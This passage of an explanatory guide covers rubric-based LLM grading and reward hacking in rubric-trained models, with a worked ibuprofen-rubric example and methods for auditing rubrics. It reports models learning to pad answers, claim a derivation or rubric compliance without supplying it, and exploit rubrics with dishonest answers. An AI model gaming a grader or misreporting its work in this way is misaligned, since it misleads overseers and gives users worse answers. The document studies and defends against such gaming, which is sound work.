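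Grading instructions can also make a specific criterion subjective. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract rubrics for research plans from published papers, and human experts approved 84% of the items. One item required a proposed system to be fully automated, which is fairly easy to check. But the judge could mark an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including a well-justified rationale and efficient use of money and effort. Two people who agree that the system is automated might still disagree about whether the plan follows those guidelines. The experts' approval shows that most items were appropriate, but not that the judge applied them as the experts would.

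### Matching the raters' standard

Adding detail to a rubric can raise agreement with people only if the detail describes what those people were grading, and two rubrics for the same essays may cover different things. Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores from the ASAP essay dataset with trait scores from its extension, ASAP++. The extension has a criterion for writing conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, which raters using the original rubric were told to ignore. A judge that applied the extension perfectly would therefore give credit for conventions when the original raters did not.

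Raters may also reward qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. In Kucia and colleagues' holistic dataset, human scores correlated with essay length at 0.71, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B's scores. The researchers interpret this as the model following the rubric more strictly than people did. Longer essays may develop their arguments better, so the difference doesn't prove that the raters were wrong. But if they did overvalue length, an LLM judge would have to make the same mistake to agree with them more closely.

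Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of the grading. Quinn's rubric, for instance, covers only how well a child recounts an event, so a judge using it could reasonably disagree with teachers who were also grading spelling.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to raters to decide how to resolve them. For the ibuprofen rubric, the judges' split over bruising would show which clause to fix, but only the doctors could say whether bruising should count.

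## How specific criteria are gamed in training

The studies of cues, layout and human agreement all graded fixed answers, but in training the grades change what the model writes. A model rewarded for meeting criteria gradually writes more of whatever scores well, which may not be what the rubric's author wanted. Raising the score without improving what the grader was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

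### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a common training procedure that repeats five steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to one question.
2. A judge marks each criterion in that question's rubric as met or not met for every answer.
3. An aggregation rule turns the verdicts on each answer into one number, the reward.
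4. The software compares each answer's reward with the average of the 16.
5. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Their aggregation rule is

reward = (points for desirable items met + points for undesirable items avoided) / (total points, ignoring minus signs)

The ibuprofen rubric has 15 points in total. The original reply earns 2 for naming paracetamol and 5 for not presenting the combination as safe, so its reward is 7/15, or about 0.47. If the judge accepts "bruise more easily", the reward rises to 12/15 = 0.8. A blank reply would get 5/15, or about 0.33, just for avoiding the penalty. (The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had no penalty items.)

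Training compares each answer's score with the average, so if a judge gives every answer 0.2 too much, the model learns nothing wrong. An error that only some answers trigger is more dangerous, even if it is rare. If a judge wrongly passes 3% of answers because they contain a certain kind of phrase, a benchmark score would barely change, but in training those answers beat the average and the phrase becomes more common. Developers therefore need to know both whether a cue sways the judge and what earns points without the intended quality. The model will tend to learn whatever earns those points, even without any intent to deceive.

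### Judge errors and rubric faults

An answer can earn undeserved points because the judge makes an error or because the rubric has a fault. If a reply to the ibuprofen question mentions "possible risks" and the judge marks the bleeding item as met, the judge has made an error, because a better judge would have rejected the reply under the same criterion.

A reply can recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol and still earn full marks if no rubric item covers the dose. This is a fault in the rubric, and a model in training makes many thousands of attempts, any of which may exploit it.

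Researchers can find judge errors by regrading the same answers with the same rubric but better judges. To look for faults in the rubric, they can have those judges choose between answers without it.

### Training with a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. For each set, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

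Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. They calculated what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with panel before training | New credit rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
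| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share doesn't prove that false credit became more common, because it would also rise if genuine improvements became rarer. But the scores also diverged. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the panel's average score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until about the end of training.

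On HealthBench, the same model's score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

An ordinary accuracy test would have given only a mild warning of the gaming. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 when compared with medical experts' verdicts on other models' answers. The panel members were about as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B, scoring between 79.7 and 80.9, so some of the credit they rejected in its runs may have been correct.

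Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, though the judge had been instructed to pass a criterion only if every part was met. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the descriptions behind this classification, so the classification isn't an independent check of the panel's verdicts.

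They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrank as the model learned to write such answers without the rubric. It stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score didn't indicate when to stop training.

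### What a stronger judge did not fix

The strong judge's medical run still produced answers that the panel disliked. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model's on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
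| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on items that reward avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of inclusion items the model satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers (26% to 60%). The share of avoidance items it satisfied fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

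Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Answers that satisfied more of the "contains something" items tended to have more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01).

Even without the rubric, the panel had a standard to judge by. Its prompt named the five qualities in the table, described what low and high scores meant, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The reversal therefore shows that the training rubrics gave too little weight to qualities that this second, broader rubric emphasised. That is still a serious fault if doctors and patients care about those qualities.

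Judge quality also mattered a great deal. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### When one criterion makes up for another

A rubric can include the most important criterion and still reward an answer that fails it. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria. One concerns the most important decision, such as whether to send a patient to hospital, and the other four concern useful details. An answer that gets the decision wrong can still earn 80% of the points by including those details.

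| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the right decision | not met | met |
| Detail 1 | met | met |
| Detail 2 | met | met |
| Detail 3 | met | not met |
| Detail 4 | met | not met |
| Score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

If these were the only answers to the question, the average score would be 0.7 and training would make Answer A more likely, although it gives the patient the wrong advice. This would happen even though the judge made no errors, because the aggregation rule lets points for details make up for a wrong decision.

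*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with different aggregation rules. It measured two outcomes on a scale of 0 to 100. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and the trained models' figures are averages over three runs.

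| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With a weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.1. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

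The incentive to game the criteria was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

In an all-or-nothing group, the criteria earn credit only if all of them are met. If the decision shares a group with details 1 and 2, and details 3 and 4 form a second group, Answer A scores 0.4 and Answer B scores 0.6. But the result depends on the grouping. If Answer B had met details 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, it would have failed both groups and scored 0, below Answer A, which has the wrong decision.

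Mahmoud and colleagues blame under-specified rubrics for the decline in quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this, because changing the aggregation rule recovered between 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness without any change to the wording of the criteria. This is good evidence that compensation contributes, but it leaves more than 60% of the loss unexplained. The paper itself attributes part of the damage to missing criteria, since no item forbade burying the decision or recommending a needless test. In science, changing only the aggregation rule recovered at most 3.2 points, while also rewriting the criteria recovered 7.5.

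The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the judge's task changed too. The judge returned one verdict for each group instead of separate verdicts that software then combined. Considering several requirements together might make a judge stricter, or it might make it more lenient, given how often Mahmoud and colleagues' judges passed criteria that were only partly met. Keeping the separate verdicts and combining them in software would isolate the rule's effect.

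Judge errors also grew during training. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed. By the end, it passed them on nearly half.

The controls for length and weight also have limits. The weighted sum had made answers four times as long as the untrained model's, so answers 42% shorter were probably still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of the decision would fix the five-criterion example (Answer A would score 4/7 and Answer B 5/7), but in the experiment, tripling the weight of the critical items did not help, perhaps because the model could satisfy many of them with a brief mention.

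Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models also compared answers without the training rubrics, and they disagreed about science. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of science pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 94% and 66% of pairs respectively.

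### Claims in place of content

A model can also earn points by asserting that its answer meets the criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a physics question asked for a derivation. The trained model said that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. It didn't provide the derivation, but the judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. Another model supplied formulas and scored 0.648.

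The first model learned by copying complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then trained on rubric rewards. After 600 steps of the second stage, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 75.2% of its answers to science questions. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

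| Stage of grading | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original verdicts | 0.830 |
| After regrading with quotations | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The flagged answers lost about 0.57 points each, more than the averages show, because the averages include unflagged answers that kept their original scores. The new instructions caused most of the drop. Removing credit for missing or empty quotations made little further difference.

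The original verdicts had also become less useful for training. For 41% of questions, all eight of the model's answers received full marks, so the rubric did not distinguish between them.

In its first stage, the other model instead wrote its own text and learned to match the larger model's word probabilities at each point. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading those lowered its average from 0.894 to 0.889. The small fall is weak evidence that its answers were sound, because regrading 1.7% of them could have lowered the average by at most 0.017. The low flag rate is better evidence, although the search covered only certain phrases.

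The difference may arise because the larger model was instructed to maximise its rubric score. The first model may have copied claims of compliance from the larger model's answers, and the rewards then reinforced those claims. But without that instruction, the model increasingly wrote outlines of answers, with lines such as "Provide a quantitative example", and the judge gave credit as if the content were there. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

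The gap between the two methods was much smaller in Wang and colleagues' final comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini used strict instructions to grade every answer to a separate set of science questions. The 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.682 and 0.735. The collapse may therefore be specific to certain runs or stages of training.

### One overall score as the reward

The evidence doesn't support going back to a general quality judgement because of these failures. In the medical experiment, one overall score from 1 to 10 worked about as well as the rewritten groups and much better than the weighted sum. However, the judge still read the full checklist before choosing the score, so the result is an argument against adding up separate verdicts and not evidence that a vague standard is safer.

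*Rubrics as Rewards*, as cited in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), reported that rubric rewards produced relative gains over ratings on a numbered scale of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so it resembles the reward more closely than GPQA-Diamond does. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more persuasive evidence of real improvement because its answers are checked without a rubric.

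### Testing rubrics before training

Researchers can find some rubric faults without training a model. Qin and colleagues wrote 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One task called for an exact probability, though its documents contained no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one item for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the problem scored 36.

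Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on a written statement of what an honest answer could claim were never exploited on those 45 tasks, partly because the checker used the same statement to decide which answers were dishonest.

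The rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, 33% of rubrics counted as exploited with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation on the 45 tasks, for example from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, but didn't eliminate it. These tasks are also unusual, since most questions have an answer.

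*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that tries to repair rubrics automatically. The system first writes a bad answer that gets full marks. If a quality judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, the system revises the rubric. It keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia, so the system adds a check for that error.

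On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. A version that described possible defects without writing an actual bad answer reached only 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than additional ones.

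Yang and colleagues then trained three models with the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style. This is consistent with less reward hacking, but the researchers didn't measure hacking directly, and some margins were as small as 0.1 percentage points. One model also performed every step of the repair process except marking the criteria, so a defect it can't recognise could survive every round.

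The search also misses bad answers that get less than full marks. The answer with the wrong decision and four correct details scores 0.8, so it would never trigger a repair. RubricArmor's reward is the fraction of criteria met, so training could still favour that answer over the one with the right decision.

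## Writing and testing criteria

A rubric's author can prevent some of these failures while drafting and check for others before relying on the scores. The steps below rewrite the ibuprofen rubric. Experiments support some of them, others are only reasonable practice, and no experiment has tested the whole sequence. The clinical content is illustrative, and a doctor or pharmacist would have to approve it before anyone used it.

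### From a purpose to separate items

The author begins by writing down what the score should measure. For the ibuprofen question, that might be:

> Does the reply tell a person on a blood thinner, who has not yet taken ibuprofen, what they need to know to avoid a dangerous bleed?

This statement of purpose settles several grading questions in advance. A reply that mentions only bruising has not given the warning, because a bruise is not a dangerous bleed. The rubric can ignore tone, and it can leave out advice about a tablet already taken because this person is asking beforehand. When Han and Kim's editor clarified a rubric without information about what the human raters meant, judges agreed more with one another but not with people. That result supports writing the purpose down, which is reasonable practice, though their experiment didn't test it. Someone with authority over the standard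 has to make these decisions.

Next, the rubric's author splits the purpose into items that each check for one thing. "Warns about bleeding and recommends a pharmacist" should be two items, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often pass a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it. People who know the standard should do the splitting. When RAND's researchers had a model do it, the judges' scores moved further from the experts' on both benchmarks where they tried it.

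Code can check some rubric items without a judge. For example, a rubric might limit replies to 100 words because a warning is easy to miss in a long reply, and a word counter can check that limit. There is good evidence for using code for such items. A program can check every instruction in IFEval exactly, but the twelve judges that Pombal and colleagues tested were right on only 81% to 91% of them. In 100 chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch built, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long.

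A check written in code applies its rule exactly, so a 100-word limit fails a reply of 101 words even though no reader would notice the difference. The rubric's author should also avoid replacing the quality they care about with something easy to count. For example, a search for the word "bleeding" would pass a reply that denies any risk of bleeding.

For terms that remain open to interpretation, the rubric writer adds one example that passes and one that fails, both close to the threshold. For instance, "You are more likely to bleed" meets the bleeding item, but "you may bruise more easily" does not. Examples usually help a little. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded answers to college chemistry questions, its accuracy on 819 verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. In the chatbot test, removing three examples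 lowered the accuracy of two judges by 0.6 and 2.7 points and raised that of a third by 2.1. Rao and Callison-Burch balance passes and fails among their examples so that the judge doesn't infer that most work passes.

### What the judge returns

A yes-or-no item suits a question with a defensible threshold, such as whether the reply states the risk, while a scale suits a quality that comes in degrees, such as how clearly the reply explains it. The evidence doesn't favour either format in general. In the chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the only yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four criteria with ordered levels. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the criteria covered different qualities and a scale offers more ways to be wrong. On the four scales, the model was within one level of the reference 85%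 to 93% of the time. A language model also wrote the reference labels, so the figures don't measure agreement with people.

An item can describe something the reply should contain or a fault it should avoid. A rubric needs both, because one that lists almost only desirable features rewards long answers. If a fault item is worded "Does not present the combination as safe", the judge has to answer yes when the fault is absent, which seems to have misled two of Han and Kim's judges. It is simpler to ask whether the reply presents the combination as safe and have software apply the penalty. This is reasonable practice, although judges overrate their own work slightly more on fault items.

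The judge can grade one rubric item per request or the whole list at once. Separate requests stop one verdict from influencing the next and remove any effect of the items' order. They cost more, since five items take five requests. They can also slightly increase self-preference and lead judges to report faults that aren't there. An author with a short list and a strong judge should try both methods on a sample and compare the verdicts with human ones.

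The judge should be able to answer "cannot be determined" as well as "met" or "not met". Otherwise, it has to guess when a reply breaks off mid-sentence or a claim depends on a document the judge doesn't have. Scoring this third answer needs care. If a reply earns 7 of 10 points and the judge can't determine the remaining 3-point item, Autorubric can skip the item, which gives 7/7 = 1.0, or count it as zero, which gives 0.7. If developers used the score that skips items as a reward, a model could gain by being unclear.

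Finally, every "met" verdict should come with a quotation, and software should check that the quoted words appear in the reply. In Wang and colleagues' tests on physics and science answers, stricter instructions that included this requirement removed most of the credit for claiming to meet a criterion without doing so. Quotations protect much less against cues, since requiring evidence barely reduced harmful flips in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Wrong "not met" verdicts are also harder to check, because a judge can't quote something that is absent.

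### Combining the verdicts

The rubric's author should write the aggregation rule into the rubric and have software apply it, since judges often pick winners that the rubric doesn't support. Pan and colleagues recommend computing the result from the criterion scores and recording any trade-off added later. The judge then doesn't need to see each criterion's point value, which HealthBench already hides from its judge.

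A declared trade-off between criteria still has to match what people want. Pan and colleagues tested this on human ratings from the HUMAINE dataset. Allowing only certain weightings of the criteria decided 2.5 percentage points more comparisons than requiring one response to be at least as good on every criterion. The result contradicted the raters' overall choice in 3.9% of those extra comparisons, compared with 0.9% of the comparisons that needed no trade-off.

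For the ibuprofen question, no amount of useful detail should make up for a missing warning, so the bleeding item becomes a requirement, and any answer that fails it scores 0. But if all 16 answers to a question fail the item during training, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the useful differences among them.

One general question stays in the rubric to catch problems that the listed items miss: "Apart from these items, does anything in the reply put this reader at risk?" It might catch a reply that tells people who have already taken one tablet to take another with food. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel detected a decline in quality that the training rubric had missed, which is some evidence for including such a question. But the answer is a general judgement and so is open to cues, so it should appear beside the score without changing it. If the same problem keeps appearing,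 the rubric's author can add an item for it.

### The finished rubric

| Item | Checked by | Example that meets it | Example that does not | Effect if met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding | Judge | "You are more likely to bleed" | "You may bruise more easily" | 4 points (required) |
| 2. Tells the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking a dose | Judge | "Check with a pharmacist before you take any" | "A pharmacist can help if you have any concerns" | 3 points |
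| 3. Names paracetamol as an alternative | Judge | "Many people take paracetamol instead" | "Other painkillers are available" | 2 points |
| 4. Has at most 100 words | Code | 100 words | 101 words | 1 point |
| 5. Presents the combination as safe | Judge | "A few tablets will do no harm" | "Some people take both, but it is risky" | Score becomes 0 |
| 6. Recommends more paracetamol than the supplied leaflet allows | Judge with leaflet | "Take double the dose on the leaflet" | "Follow the dose on the leaflet" | Score becomes 0 |

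The rules that go with it are:

- The judge answers "met", "not met" or "cannot be determined" and quotes the reply for every "met".
- The score is 0 if item 1 is not met or if item 5 or 6 is met. Otherwise, it is the points earned divided by 10.
- If the judge can't determine item 1, 5 or 6, a person decides. If it can't determine item 2 or 3, the item earns no points and the report shows the reason.
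- The report shows the answer to the general question separately.

The bleeding item is worth 4 points instead of the original 5, because a reply that fails it now scores 0 overall and one point is needed for the word limit. The reply that mentions only bruising now scores 0. It scored 0.2 or 0.7 under the first version, depending on how the judge read one phrase. The one-sentence reply, "Taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding", scores 5/10 = 0.5. A reply that adds advice to ask a pharmacist first and names paracetamol scores 1.0.

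### Taking cues out of the prompt

Deleting a cue removes its influence entirely, whereas better criteria only reduce it at best. In the threshold model, deletion sets *c* to 0, so the shift disappears regardless of the cue's weight or how close the work is to the threshold. Deletion works with any rubric, even "rate the quality from 1 to 5". Paired experiments provide direct evidence for this, because their baseline is the same prompt without the cue.

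To decide what to delete, the author can ask which item needs each piece of context. The ibuprofen judge needs the user's question, because the reply makes sense only if the user takes a blood thinner. Item 6 needs the leaflet, but if each item is graded in a separate request, the other requests can leave it out. No item needs the name of the model that wrote the reply, its score in an earlier screening, or a warning about what will happen to models with low scores.

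Information that is unnecessary in one grading task may be necessary in another. A judge that checks whether an answer follows current medical guidance needs the date of the guidance. A teacher's rubric for second-grade writing needs the grade level but not the pupil's name.

A reviewer's note is harder to classify because it may be right, as some of Brown and colleagues' notes were. If the note points to evidence, such as a missing database record, the pipeline can give the judge that evidence without the reviewer's conclusion. If the note contains only a conclusion, software can compare it with the judge's independent verdict afterwards and send disagreements to a person, which is reasonable practice but takes human time.

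Some cues are part of the work itself, so deletion can't remove them. For example, an essay may reveal the writer's first language, and an LLM judge may give a higher score to a program whose style resembles the judge's own.

### PReMISE and the audit of rubrics

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, describe a way to audit and repair a rubric as a whole. They treat a rubric as the specification of a measurement. If a judge *J* scores response *x* to prompt *p* under rubric *r*, the measuring instrument is

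*M<sub>J,r</sub>*(*p*, *x*) = *J*(*p*, *x*; *r*)

so the same judge with a different rubric is a different instrument. Their example is a shop whose policy allows 30 days for returning electronics. Under a rubric that asks for a helpful, factual and clear answer, a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60.

The audit covers structure, reliability, preference fit and robustness. Three judge models assess structure by checking whether each criterion measures one thing, has consistent scoring conditions, depends only on information in the record, defines concretely what earns a high or low score, and has clear limits. Item 6 of the ibuprofen rubric would fail the check on available information if the record didn't include the leaflet. Reliability is whether verdicts hold across judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criterion. Preference fit is how well the rubric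 captures people's choices between responses. To test robustness, an attacking model reads a criterion and writes responses that should score highly while violating its intent. The "verified fool rate" is the share of these attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that another model confirms as exploits.

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, and none was best on every measure. One method's criteria had the lowest fool rate of the six, 30%, but applied to just 3% of the prompts in one dataset. The structural checks also assess criteria one at a time, so they can miss conflicts between them. One rubric from PReMISE has an item requiring the response to accept the user's premise and another requiring it to correct false claims immediately.

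When the audit finds that a criterion is easy to fool, a model rewrites it using seven permitted kinds of repair:

| Repair | Fault it addresses | How it might apply to the ibuprofen rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability condition | The item applies where it is irrelevant | Use item 1 only if the user takes a blood thinner |
| "Do not reward" clause | Surface features earn credit | Give no credit for a general disclaimer |
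| Maximum score | A fatal flaw leaves a high score | Give 0 if the reply presents the combination as safe |
| Splitting | One item covers several qualities | Separate the warning from the advice to ask a pharmacist |
| Observable wording | The wording is abstract | Replace "shows concern for safety" with "states that the combination raises the risk of bleeding" |
| Known false positive | A familiar trick fools the judge | Add that mentioning "possible risks" is not enough |
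| No compensation | Other points make up for a core failure | Give no points for items 2 to 4 unless item 1 is met |

Each revised criterion can have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming. On average, the repairs lowered the fool rate of PReMISE's own rubrics from 46.4% to 36.0%. They barely changed accuracy in predicting human preferences or agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.531 to 0.519). Repairs made without considering their effect on reliability lowered the fool rate further, to 29.9%, but also lowered alpha to 0.488.

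More than a third of the attacks still succeeded after the standard repair. The exact rates depend on the model that confirmed the exploits. In a check on 42 responses, that model flagged 22 as exploits. A majority of three human annotators agreed with 16 of those flags and found 3 exploits that the model had missed.

A separate fix is to delete criteria that distinguish between responses without favouring the one people preferred. For example, a brevity criterion might distinguish between the responses in many pairs, but people might prefer the shorter one only half the time. Deleting such criteria raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. Most of the gain came from one of the four datasets, where accuracy rose by about 10 points, compared with 1 to 2 points on each of the others.

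The judges did about as well with no rubric as with the repaired ones. Across five of the six combinations of judge and prompt, average accuracy was 65.1% with the original rubrics, 68.5% with the repaired ones and 68.7% with none. The average leaves out the sixth combination because it often failed to return a usable verdict without a rubric. The repair reversed the harm from the original rubrics but didn't make the judges better at predicting what people prefer than they were without a rubric. A rubric can still be useful for other reasons, such as showing which requirement a reply failed.

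PReMISE also bears on whether to publish criteria. Its precise criteria had a fool rate of 46%, compared with 33% for four broad ones such as "helpfulness" and "clarity". Roy and colleagues explain that precise wording gives the attacker a clear target. But every attacker could read the criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much hiding them would help. Hiding them offers limited protection in training, because the model gradually learns from its rewards what scores well. Hiding criteria also prevents students and developers from learning the standard or contesting a verdict. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria and keep the test cases private.

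### A test for cues

An audit like this doesn't show whether a particular cue moves verdicts, or whether a new rubric helps. For that, the author can run the crossed design with a placebo added. Every reply receives a verdict under the old and the new rubric in three conditions:

| Condition | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| No cue | None |
| Placebo | "Note: the second archive folder contains this reply." |
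| Cue | "Note: a senior hospital pharmacist wrote this reply." |

Comparing the cue with the placebo isolates the effect of the note's claim. The author should choose in advance which verdict to compare, such as the one on the bleeding item in its old and new wording.

The judge should grade each reply three times in every condition, and the majority verdict should count, because a single run can mislead. When Roy and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on the same pairs, at least one verdict differed from the majority for 26% of pairs. In a separate check, they sampled the judge repeatedly without changing the rubric, and about 60% of the rubric's apparent failures became correct. An author who had rewritten the rubric after seeing those failures could easily have credited the new wording with the improvement. A second set of three runs without a cue shows how many majority verdicts change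 by chance.

The test should use new replies, not the ones the rubric's examples came from, and should include enough borderline replies that a cue could change some verdicts. People need to decide the correct verdicts beforehand so that harmful flips can be counted. A few replies should also appear in an altered version that ought to change the verdict, for instance without the sentence about bleeding, to expose a rubric that fails every reply.

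### How many items the test needs

Suppose the author wants to detect a net shift of 3 percentage points between the placebo and the cue, and expects 10% of paired verdicts to change. That means 6.5% change in one direction and 3.5% in the other. Only the changed verdicts carry information about the shift. With *δ* for the net shift and *ψ* for the share of verdicts that change, the approximate number of items is

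*n* = (1.96√*ψ* + 0.84√(*ψ* − *δ*²))² / *δ*²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size if it exists. For this example,

*n* = (1.96 × 0.3162 + 0.84 × 0.3148)² / 0.03² ≈ 870

With 870 items, about 87 verdicts should change, for a net change of about 26. If the cue had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of √87, or about 9.3. The expected net change is therefore 2.8 standard deviations from zero, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

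The number depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Verdicts that change | Items to detect a 3-point shift | Items to detect a 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 | about 155 |
| 10% | about 870 | about 310 |
| 20% | about 1,740 | about 630 |

Repeated runs remove some of the chance changes in verdicts. If taking the majority of three runs reduced the share of changed verdicts from 20% to 10%, the test would need half as many items. It would need more requests in total, but requests usually cost less than human labels. With 870 items, two rubrics, three conditions and three runs, the test takes 15,660 verdicts.

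That is enough to find a 3-point shift under either rubric but not to show that the new rubric is better. If the old rubric has a 3-point shift and the new one has none, detecting the difference takes about 1,740 items, assuming that 10% of verdicts change under each rubric and that the changes are independent. If the new rubric only halves the shift, detecting the difference takes about 7,000 items. Several replies to the same question provide less information than the same number of replies to different questions, so a test set built from a few questions needs to be even larger.

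An author who doesn't have the resources to do this should report the shift under each rubric with its 95% interval. If 870 items show no net shift and 10% of verdicts change, the interval runs from about −2.1 to +2.1 points. That rules out a large effect of this cue on this judge, but not a shift of 1 or 2 points.
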